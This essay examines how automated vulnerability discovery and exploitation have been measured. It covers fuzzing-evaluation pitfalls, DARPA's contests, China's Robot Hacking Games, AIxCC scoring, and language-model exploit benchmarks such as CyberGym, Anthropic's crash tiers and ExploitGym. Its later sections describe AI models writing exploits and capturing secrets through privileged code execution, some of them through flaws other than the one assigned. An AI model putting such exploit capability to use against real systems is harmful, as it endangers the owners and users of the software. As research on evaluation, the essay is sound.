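The most serious problem was that researchers counted crashes as if they were bugs. Fuzzers try to discard duplicates, and AFL treats a crash as unique if the program took a different enough path through its code. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed a program called cxxfilt and that AFL had classed as unique. They ran each input on 812 versions of the program to find which code change stopped the crash. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes. AFLFast had found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but its lead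 in actual bugs was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them worked better, but it still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs and put some crashes from different bugs in the same group. The Debian study counted its bugs in much the same way, so its total may also be inflated.

Practice had improved by the 2024 review, though not enough. The share of papers that didn't give the number of runs had fallen from 53% in 2018 to 14%. The share that used a statistical test to compare fuzzers had risen from zero, among the 32 earlier papers, to 37%.

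Some of those tests could never have found a difference. The usual one, the Mann–Whitney U test, uses only the ranking of the runs. If researchers run two fuzzers three times each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between them, and in two of these one fuzzer has the top three. Two equally good fuzzers would therefore produce a result this lopsided 10% of the time. Researchers normally want this probability to be below 5%, so three runs each can't be enough, even if one fuzzer covers 1,000 branches every time and the other covers 1,200. With five runs each, the probability falls to 0.8%. But 55% of the papers used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, which is often too few to detect a smaller difference.

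Researchers have also used CVE entries as evidence that a fuzzer finds important flaws. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 entries claimed by 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43% of these flaws and had ignored 20%. Of the remaining entries, 11% of the total were invalid and 26% were still hidden from the public. One group of researchers had obtained six entries for a single bug that the developers never acknowledged.

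Finally, the reviewers tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. Five of the cases were:

| Fuzzer | Claim or apparent advantage | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | More unique crashes than AFL | It found three underlying bugs and AFL found four |
| SoFi | Seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines | The engines' developers had rejected all seven |
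| DARWIN | Best coverage on 15 of 19 programs | Best coverage on 4 of 18 |
| FuzzJIT | 16% to 33% more coverage than a rival | 2% to 12% less coverage |
| FishFuzz | 8.4% more coverage on one program, measured with its own version of that program | 1.7% more with a standard version |

The reviewers chose the eight papers because the experiments had caught their attention, rather than at random, so the typical fuzzing paper is probably more reliable. The faults are also mostly in how researchers applied the methods, not in the methods themselves. Since 2018, anyone testing a fuzzer has had clear guidance on how many runs to make, how long they should last, which starting inputs to use and how to count bugs.

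### Why each new bug costs more

Böhme and Falk found that discovering each new flaw takes exponentially more machine time, because random inputs hit some flaws much less often than others.

Suppose a program has a long series of flaws. One random input in a billion triggers the first flaw, one in 2 billion triggers the second, one in 4 billion triggers the third, and so on, with each flaw half as likely as the one before. A machine runs a billion inputs a day and costs $1 a day. On average, it takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ days to trigger flaw *n* for the first time:

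| Flaw | Average machine time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 day | $1 |
| 11th | 1,024 days | $1,024 |
| 21st | about 2,900 years | about $1 million |
| 31st | about 2.9 million years | about $1 billion |

Using more machines to find the same flaws saves time but not money. With 1,024 machines, finding the 11th flaw takes a day on average, and with 2,048 it takes half a day. But if the developers use the extra machines to look for new flaws, doubling the number of machines adds only about one flaw to each day's search.

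Real programs don't have such a tidy series of flaws, but they show a similar pattern. Shirai and colleagues cite a study by Liyanage and colleagues of 32 C programs, in which each tenfold increase in running time added about the same amount of newly reached code.

This pattern favours whoever fuzzes first. If the developers in the example spend about $1,024 and fix the first 11 flaws, only one input in 1,024 billion will trigger any of the remaining flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then have to spend about $1,024 to find just one more. If the developers had never fuzzed the program, the attacker would probably have found a flaw on the first day.

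The advantage disappears if developers don't fix what they find. Ding and Le Goues found that 22% of the publicly visible OSS-Fuzz bugs had no verified fix, and these had been open for a median of 437 days. An attacker doesn't have to rediscover such a bug, because its public report links to an input that triggers it. About half of the unfixed bugs were flaky, meaning the input did not trigger them reliably, so some may be no use to an attacker.

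Developers also keep adding new code, which brings new flaws that are easy to find. According to a summary by Shirai and colleagues, Zhu and Böhme analysed about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs and found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of them. This helps explain why the service's bug totals keep rising even though the effort needed to find more bugs in old code grows exponentially.

The exponential cost also applies only to a given search method. A flaw that one random input in a trillion triggers may be obvious to a person or a language model reading the code. An attacker with a better method could find flaws that years of fuzzing had missed, and for much less than the table suggests.

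### What a clean record does not prove

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious flaws in three projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. One was GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers. In December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had tested GStreamer for seven years, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had only two active fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL, a library that most secure websites rely on, had 139 fuzz targets, and those for the compression library bzip2 reached 93% of its code.

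Poppler, which displays PDF files, had 16 fuzz targets and coverage of about 60%. But the document viewer that uses Poppler also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an old rival of the PDF format, and OSS-Fuzz's build did not include it. The GitHub researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague turned it into an attack that took over a computer when the victim opened a malicious file. In the third project, the image library Exiv2, the flaws that fuzzing had missed included some in the code that writes files. Researchers tend to focus on the code that reads files, because attackers can reach it more easily.

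Even complete coverage would not have been enough to find every flaw. GitHub gives the example of a function that divides by zero only if a field in a web request equals exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without trying that value. Other flaws need larger inputs or more time than fuzzers allow. One in the library libxml2 needed an input of more than 2 gigabytes, but AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, and fuzzers usually allow each input well under a second.

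A project can also have a clean record because its fuzzing doesn't work. GitHub warns that some projects in OSS-Fuzz fail to build and so go untested, while their developers assume that Google is protecting them. Shirai and colleagues left out more than half of OSS-Fuzz's 1,311 projects because they had fewer than ten resolved bugs. Some of these had only just joined, but the researchers think that when a project goes a long time with almost no bugs, the likely reason is a faulty set-up or shallow fuzz targets rather than good code. Even among the projects they studied, fuzzing typically reached less than 10% of newly changed code in C, C++, Java and Rust.

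OpenSSL is a harder test, because its developers had taken fuzzing seriously. Yet an AI system found all 12 of the previously unknown vulnerabilities announced in its January 2026 release, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw, of low severity, that had been there for 25 years and was found when someone repaired a broken fuzz target. Similarly, Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* reports that a Google AI system found a flaw that allowed escape from Chrome's sandbox and had been in the code for more than 13 years.

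If a language model finds a flaw in a project that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years, the model has beaten only the fuzzing that the project received. GStreamer received very little, and a person who wrote a few more fuzz targets might have found the same flaw. To show that a model is better than fuzzing in general, testers would have to compare it with fuzzers that have good fuzz targets for the same code and a similar budget.

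### Grading that stops at the crash

Fuzzing researchers have mature methods for evaluating bug-finding tools, though many of them don't follow these methods. They can measure whether a tool found a known flaw, how quickly it found it, and whether its lead over another tool could be due to chance. Researchers who built tools that write exploits automatically had nothing comparable and mostly listed their successes.

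But this research doesn't test whether the crashes can be exploited. Klees and colleagues call the number of distinct bugs found the ultimate measure of a fuzzer. They mention one tool, VUzzer, whose developers also used software to estimate whether a crash was exploitable, but an estimate is much weaker evidence than a working exploit. The grading was also meant to improve tools for software developers, not to warn anyone about what attackers could do with them.

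Finding the flaw is part of any attack that uses a new one, so measuring bug-finding measures part of an attacker's ability. This makes fuzzing results relevant to danger. If exploits were always easy to write, the number of flaws a machine found would be a good guide to how much damage it could do.

For most of this period, however, exploits were hard to write. In both the Debian study and the Cyber Grand Challenge, machines found far more crashes than they could turn into exploits, so the number of flaws they found was a poor guide to how many they could exploit. Fuzzing research could have supplied a good test of whether a language model finds flaws, but someone would have had to extend the test to cover the steps from a crash to control of the program.

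## Contests, programmes and products from 2016 to the AI Cyber Challenge

The United States held no more tests of machine attackers after the Cyber Grand Challenge, which could have been the first in a regular series. DARPA moved the research into separate programmes, and the winning team built a business around finding bugs. In 2023 DARPA launched another contest for autonomous systems, but the systems had to find and fix flaws, not exploit them. China copied the 2016 contest and held its own version repeatedly, but has made few details public.

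### DARPA's programmes after 2016

Cary (2021) reports in *Robot Hacking Games*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that DARPA never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge. After 2016, the agency split research on automated exploitation and patching among separate programmes. Cary argues that this removed the field's focal point and reduced the public incentive for researchers to build complete systems.

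In 2021, Cary listed three such programmes. Assured Micropatching dealt with patches. Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) combined automated tools with people to find flaws. Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) probably did most of the work on exploitation, since neither of the others seems to have covered it.

CHESS paired automated tools with people instead of testing the machine alone. Ruoyu Wang, who was on the Mechanical Phish team in 2016 and later worked on CHESS, told Simonite for *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* that automated tools didn't detect when they were stuck and should request a person's help. That is a sensible way to find more bugs, but a score for the pair doesn't show what the machine could do by itself. DARPA may also have tested machine-written exploits inside these programmes, but without a public scoreboard,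 outsiders had no good way to tell whether machines were better at attacking in 2021 than in 2016.

### China's Robot Hacking Games

Chinese officials had followed the Cyber Grand Challenge since 2014. Cary traces much of their interest to Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank. Xu compared Mayhem's brief lead over some human teams with the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol earlier in 2016. In 2017, Xu urged China to speed up its work on "robots" that could attack, defend and repair software.

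The first International Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan later that year. Even the coloured lights on the server racks resembled those at DARPA's contest. It had 22 teams, 19 of them Chinese and one each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military academy, won. A source told Cary that one Chinese team had copied code published by a competitor in DARPA's contest. Chinese policy documents linked the technology to AI, but Cary notes that neither these systems nor DARPA's used machine learning.

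By September 2021, China had held at least seven of these contests, or at least a dozen including preliminary rounds. The company IntegrityTech hosted all of them, but the government bodies in charge changed. The Ministry of Education and a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, managed the first three. A university belonging to the military's hacking branch helped oversee one in 2019, and a laboratory under the military's weapons-development department ran another in 2021.

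These contests tested exploitation as well as finding and patching flaws. Cary reports that the first one was scored differently from DARPA's but doesn't give the rules. Schneier's *AIs as Computer Hackers* says that the rules seem to vary between contests and that few details are available outside China. The 2021 contest also included a game that tested people and machines together, with two people and an automated system on each side.

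The Robot Hacking Games have some of what a tradition of measurement needs, because the organisers repeated them and the state supported them, although the prizes were small, at about $50,000. But there is no public evidence that the organisers reused tasks or compared scores between years, so it isn't clear from the contests whether the machines improved.

The Chinese military may still have learned a good deal from the contests. Cary argues that running them put it in an ideal position to judge the best tools and recruit the people who built them. Picking out the most effective attacking system involves measuring how dangerous the systems are, even if the army sees that danger as an opportunity. This is evidence that governments would have tested automated attackers without prompting from the AI-risk community. It is much weaker evidence that they would have published the results or used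 them to decide whether a system was safe to release.

### What ForAllSecure's customers bought

ForAllSecure used its $2 million prize to turn Mayhem into a product. Potential customers were most interested in the parts of the contest system that found defects, created test suites and checked that patches didn't break anything, so the company built these first and planned to add the rest over time. It also had to make Mayhem work with customers' ordinary Linux software, because DARPA had supplied contestants with simple programs in a form that Mayhem could run immediately.

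The company's public results also shifted from exploits to bugs. The Carnegie Mellon group had reported working exploits in 2012. When ForAllSecure later tested a heavily fuzzed library, it listed 12 bugs with their CVE numbers but reported no exploits. Three of the bugs corrupted memory in ways that might let an attacker run code, eight could leak memory and one only caused a crash.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings new technology into the armed forces, gave ForAllSecure a multimillion-dollar contract in 2017. In one trial Simonite describes, Mayhem examined the control software of a passenger plane that also has a military version and found a vulnerability within minutes. The manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. In 2020, the Pentagon awarded the company $45 million to spread the tool across the armed forces.

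Commercial customers wanted to find bugs with less effort. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, made Mayhem a standard part of its testing after the tool produced images that crashed the company's image-resizing software. A Cloudflare engineer told Simonite that fuzzers usually needed too much adjustment for each new program and that Mayhem needed less.

ForAllSecure later renamed itself Mayhem Security, and Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, bought it in November 2025. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reports that Mayhem Security had 11 employees and that the price was not public. Mayhem Security had raised $36 million from investors, according to SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*. By then it sold automated penetration testing for application code and for the interfaces programs use to exchange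 data. Bugcrowd calls it an "AI offensive security provider". In the security industry, "offensive" usually means attacking a customer's own systems with permission.

### Did anyone want to buy attacks?

A simple explanation for the missing exploits is that buyers pay for fixed bugs, not for proof that the bugs can be exploited. ForAllSecure's early market research supports this. Once a developer can see that a bug is real and serious, fixing it may take less work than finding out what an attacker could do with it.

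Governments, however, did want attack tools. Brumley told Brett, in *From Research to Reality*, that after the 2016 contest ForAllSecure heard from the US Defense Department and from abroad, and that most of the interest "revolved around offense", but the company was not interested in becoming an offence company. Simonite reports that China and Israel had both offered contracts, and that Brumley put aside Mayhem's offensive abilities because he thought defence was more important. This account comes from the company and flatters it, but Brumley had little reason to invent the demand for attack tools, since such demand could make customers for a defensive product uneasy.

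Companies also wanted proof that a bug was real, but they didn't need to see a full attack. Brumley said that ForAllSecure could show "an actual exploit" for every problem it reported, so customers didn't waste time on false alarms. He was probably using "exploit" loosely to mean any input that triggers the flaw. An input that crashes the guest book is enough to convince its owner, who then doesn't need to pay for the upper rungs of the exploitation ladder.

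The explanation is therefore roughly right about companies but wrong about governments. Governments that buy attack tools presumably test them but have strong reasons to keep the results secret, so the lack of public measurements after 2016 doesn't show that nobody was measuring.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge began

In August 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest for systems that use AI to find and fix flaws in software. Security Conversations' *DARPA's Perri Adams on CTF hacking, new $20M AI Cyber Challenge* (2023) put the prize money at $20 million, and DARPA (2024) later reported a total of $29.5 million. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined in March 2024 because hospitals are frequent targets of cyberattacks.

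Perri Adams, a DARPA programme manager, created the contest. Adams had previously worked for government customers at two defence contractors (DARPA, *Perri Adams*) and had helped to organise DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest (NDSS Symposium). The idea therefore came from someone with a background in security, which is the clearest sign so far that the security field would have tested language models on some hacking-related skills without the AI-risk community.

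Andrew Carney, who ran the contest by the time of the final, explained why DARPA held it in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode. Critical infrastructure depends on open-source software that volunteers often maintain, and it is under constant attack. Many projects already looked for vulnerabilities automatically, but fixing them lagged behind. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists six objectives for the final, such as helping to start new companies and getting open-source projects to adopt AI tools, but learning what an AI attacker could do is not among them.

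AI companies helped from early on. OpenAI's head of security discussed the company's role in DARPA's *The AI Cyber Challenge* (2023). For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team. Microsoft provided cloud computing credits for the semifinal and, with the Open Source Security Foundation, expert advice.

Many security researchers doubted language models at first. Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA office responsible for the contest, said on the podcast that people in the field had expected traditional program analysis to win. They changed their minds as the contest went on. The contest probably led sceptical researchers to run some tests of language models sooner than they otherwise would have.

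### Two points for a crash, six for a patch

The contest began with 42 teams, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. In the final, the seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), many of whom competed in the contest and some of whom organised it, describe its design in detail in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

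The targets were real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted most of the flaws so that language models could not have seen them in training, and based them on old vulnerabilities. The systems got the source code and the fuzz targets.

In some tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In others, the system also got a recent change to the code and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. For example, if a developer deleted the guest book's length check, the system would see the deleted line and have to produce a message that crashed the new version.

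DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through one of the fuzz targets. A PoV was any input that reliably caused such a crash, and it earned up to 2 points. A patch earned up to 6 points if it preserved the program's functions and stopped every PoV for that flaw, including those from rival teams. A system could earn points for a patch without having its own PoV. It could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning about a possible flaw was correct.

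The value of each submission fell steadily to half by the deadline. If *s* is the share of the time remaining, the time multiplier is:

τ = ½ + *s*/2

A system could also "bundle" a PoV with the patch that fixed it. A correct bundle added half of the PoV and patch's combined points, and an incorrect one subtracted the same amount. Including a matching warning in the bundle added 3 more points.

To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy term. If *r* is the share of submissions that were correct, this was:

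accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Suppose a system crashes the guest book with half the time left, earning 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points. It then patches the flaw with a quarter of the time left, earning 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. Bundling the two adds 2.625, for a total of 7.875. If the system had also submitted three useless patches, only half of its six submissions would have been correct, reducing the multiplier to 0.9375 and the total to about 7.4. The penalty for some guessing was therefore small, but a system that was right only 20% of the time would have lost 41% of its points.

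These rules rewarded repair far more than discovery. An instant PoV, patch and bundle together earned 12 points, while an instant PoV alone earned 2. A system that found every flaw immediately but never wrote a patch could have earned only a sixth of the points available for finding and fixing them.

### What the seven systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. Those 43 are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the ones found, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older reports give lower percentages.

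In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. They had clearly improved by the final, but the organisers had also relaxed the semifinal rule that a patch counted only if the same system had submitted a PoV for the flaw. The teams also had more control over their own computing in the final.

Every team's system also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The systems produced 11 patches for them, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for Java. Zhang and colleagues give higher totals of 25 flaws and 12 patches, probably because they used later data.

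DARPA also reported a cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The presentation defines this as the cost of one successful PoV, patch, bundle or judgement of a warning. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, the total would pay for about 2,360 successes.

The number of successes that scored must have been much lower. A scoring PoV earned at least 1 point, a patch at least 3 and a correct judgement at least half a point, before the accuracy multiplier. Given those minimums, the final scores allow for fewer than 800 scoring submissions, at an average cost of more than $440 each. The $152 figure probably includes duplicates, since one team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. The seven teams together spent about $5,000 per distinct flaw, including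 the 18 real ones. This overstates what one system would need, because the teams often found the same flaws, but it is more comparable with a bounty for a new bug than the $152 figure is.

The final ranking is also a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws:

| Team | Final score | Points from PoVs | Points from patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 |
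| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

As in 2016, a system could lose through breakdowns rather than weak hacking. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second for PoVs but sixth overall, because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring, probably because the compiled Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space.

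Patches were also harder to grade than crashes or exploits. Opening a shell proves that an exploit works, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents working PoVs for the planted flaws and asked them for patches. Security experts then examined the patches that passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of those from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 46% of those from a simpler agent. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others subtly changed what the program did.

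### What language models added to fuzzing

The 86% result doesn't show how much language models contributed, because all seven systems also used fuzzers. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each fuzz target. They did this three times and counted every flaw that at least one run found.

| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
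|---|---|---|---|
| In the final | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the contest systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found 54% of the flaws, partly because the organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find in order to test patching. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, mostly in Java. They also appear to have missed two that ordinary fuzzing could find, since they found 54 flaws in total, not 56.

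Language models probably deserve most of the credit for finding the 22 flaws. Three teams relied mainly on basic fuzzing and language models, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but in these tasks it didn't help them find any flaws that other teams missed.

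The models were especially useful when an input had to follow complicated rules. Reaching one flaw required a PDF file containing a particular kind of form, and random changes nearly always break such a file. A model could read the source code, work out the format and write a short Python program to generate a valid file. Other flaws required input that would survive compression or a change of encoding. The models still failed when they had to work through several steps of encryption without making a mistake.

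Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not rerun each system without its language models, which would have been the most direct test. More time or better starting files might also have let the fuzzers find more. Each team chose its own mix of language models, so the contest's results describe seven complete systems using mid-2025 models and don't rate any particular model.

### What DARPA kept from 2016 and what it dropped

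*ATLANTIS (2025)*, Team Atlanta's description of its winning system, contrasts the simplified programs of 2016 with the real software that the later contest was meant to secure. The rules of the two finals differed in several ways:

| | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Small services written for the contest, without source code | Real open-source programs, with source code |
| What counted as proof | Control of two registers, or a leak of secret memory | A repeatable crash |
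| Attacks on rivals | Central to the game | None, though rivals' PoVs tested each patch |
| How the parts combined | Attack, defence and availability multiplied together | Points for PoVs, patches, judgements and bundles added together |
| Score for doing nothing | Enough for about third place | Zero |

The 2025 scoring was better in two ways: an idle system got nothing, and the teams knew the formula in advance. But the standard of proof fell to roughly that of the 2015 qualifier. Crashing the guest book with 200 As would have earned full marks, though it would have earned nothing in the 2016 final.

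Some PoVs showed more than a crash. The planted flaws included command injection, in which a program runs commands hidden in its input. An input that triggers such a flaw may already be most of an exploit, but a system got no extra points for going further. Several teams had what they called an "exploit agent", which only triggered a flaw once another agent had reached it.

The teams still competed indirectly. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a team could use its PoVs to defeat a rival's patch and lower the rival's accuracy. This tested whether a fix was complete, but not whether a system could take control of another computer.

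The AI Cyber Challenge is therefore good evidence that the security field would have measured how well AI systems find and fix flaws. It is also evidence against the idea that the field's measurement of attack simply carried over from 2016 to language models. The new contest didn't require exploits, although DARPA had already shown how to score them and many of the same people were involved and knew how to test exploitation. Trail of Bits and Shellphish competed in both contests, and Theori's Tyler Nighswander had been on the winning team in 2016.

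Leaving exploits out made sense for a contest about defence. Developers can fix a flaw without a working exploit, and because DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, rewarding exploits would have meant paying for public tools that write attacks on widely used software. The published systems helped defenders. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use them on important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the systems had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this work ended in March 2026.

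The same openness makes it harder for a public contest to measure how well systems attack. Zhang and colleagues discuss the possibility that someone could adapt the published systems to write exploits as an ethical risk of their research, but they don't test how difficult it would be. They suggest that a future contest could let systems attack one another's patches.

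## Language-model hacking tests built on the older tools

Tests published in 2026 can show whether AI systems can take control of a program, which the AI Cyber Challenge could not because it accepted a crash as proof of a flaw. Many of the software flaws used in these tests come from fuzzing archives, and some of the researchers who built the tests had earlier written exploit-generating programs or competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. But the published comparisons include only language models, so the evidence on how far the models surpass those older programs is indirect.

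### Early projects by security teams

Corporate security teams were testing language models by 2023. That December, Meta released CyberSecEval, which tested whether models wrote insecure code and whether they agreed to help with cyberattacks. It checked the code with static-analysis rules like those in an ordinary scanner. CyberSecEval 2, released in April 2024, tested whether models could exploit small programs, some with buffer overflows like the guest book's. Meta generated these programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers.

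Models scored badly, partly because of how Meta tested them. In *Project Naptime* (2024), Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-day flaws, repeated some of Meta's tests but gave the models a debugger, a Python interpreter and a tool for browsing code. They also allowed several attempts. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set of memory-corruption tests.

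Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind that searched real software for flaws. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

Google's OSS-Fuzz team used language models to write fuzz targets, which determine what code a fuzzer tests, while the fuzzer still searched that code for bugs. Google reported in November 2024 that AI-written targets had reached 370,000 more lines of code across 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities.

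### From fuzzing reports to CyberGym

An OSS-Fuzz report includes an input that crashed a program on a certain date, but it can't serve as a test on its own. The program relies on other software that has since changed, so a new build may behave differently. In *ARVO* (2024), Mei, Singaria and colleagues rebuilt the old versions. Lee and Brumley report that the collection has more than 5,000 reproducible flaws, each with a triggering input and a patch. The ARVO team included Ruoyu Wang and Yan Shoshitaishvili, who had worked on Mechanical Phish, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who had led the work on LAVA, the system that plants flaws in test programs.

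CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, turned 1,507 flaws from 188 projects into tasks. The model gets the unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. For the guest book, the description might say that the program doesn't check the length of a visitor's name. An input passes if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one.

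The best score on CyberGym was about 20% when it appeared. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

These scores don't show that models are better than fuzzers at finding flaws. A fuzzer had already triggered the OSS-Fuzz flaws in the benchmark, so a model that solved all of those tasks would only have matched the fuzzers, and with a written hint. The benchmark also leaves out flaws that fuzzers miss, where a model might add the most. But CyberGym's standard budget is only about 100 steps and $2 per task, while OSS-Fuzz runs trillions of inputs a day.

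High scores also made the strongest models hard to tell apart. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research organisation Epoch AI notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. Only harder tests clearly showed the large gap between the two models at writing exploits.

### Anthropic grades the crashes

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Among other results, it reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had written a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities. These examples are striking, but they don't show how often the model succeeds.

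Anthropic also ran a more systematic test on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. It graded the worst crash the model caused on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over which code the program runs next (tier 5). Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in only one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

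Even for Mythos Preview, fewer than 2% of the crashes gave full control. In the 2014 Debian study, a similar share of the bugs let the input overwrite the instruction pointer. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's targets had been fuzzed for years and most of the Debian programs probably had not. But in both cases, a crash count alone would have been a poor measure of how often the automated system could take control.

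Anthropic's test used the projects and entry points that fuzzing had supplied and added a measure of severity. This went beyond the usual OSS-Fuzz process, in which nobody tries to exploit the crash. Tier 5 is roughly equivalent to DARPA's 2016 standard for a Type 1 proof, which required an attacker to put a chosen number in the instruction pointer.

The result mattered because Anthropic was deciding how to release the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic first released it only to selected organisations. No public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure that skill. ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared about a month later, so they could not have influenced the original decision.

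### ExploitGym: from a crash to a secret

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after the one CyberGym tests. The model is given an input that triggers a known flaw, along with the source code and a description of the flaw, and must write a working exploit. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 OSS-Fuzz projects, and most of these tasks come from CyberGym. Another 185 involve flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The other 193 involve flaws in the Linux kernel and come from syzbot, Google's service for fuzzing kernels, and kernelCTF, Google's reward scheme for kernel exploits.

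Wang and colleagues credit OSS-Fuzz, syzbot and similar projects with providing essential infrastructure, but say they "were not designed as benchmarks". Much of the work was in converting bug reports into benchmark tasks. OSS-Fuzz builds its programs with sanitizers, which would stop most exploits at the first illegal memory access. The researchers rebuilt each program without sanitizers and repaired builds that no longer worked. They also wrote standard instructions for the models and made it possible to switch common defences on or off.

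The researchers checked for success with a method borrowed from capture-the-flag contests. Each target holds a flag, a freshly generated secret that the attacker has no permission to read. A model can get it only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. An AI judge then reads the record of the attack to decide whether the model used the assigned flaw or an easier one.

These are the results with a two-hour limit and the defences off. The last column shows how many of the successes in the column before it could be repeated with standard defences on:

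| Model | Secrets captured | Captured through the assigned flaw | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The official score counts the secrets captured through the assigned flaw, which is right for judging how serious that flaw is. The larger count, which includes secrets captured through other flaws, is a better measure of attacking ability because an attacker can use any flaw that works. Some models abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for another by reading the code, and in a few cases by fuzzing the program. Old versions of software also have flaws that are now public, so the models may have found some of these alternatives from memory.

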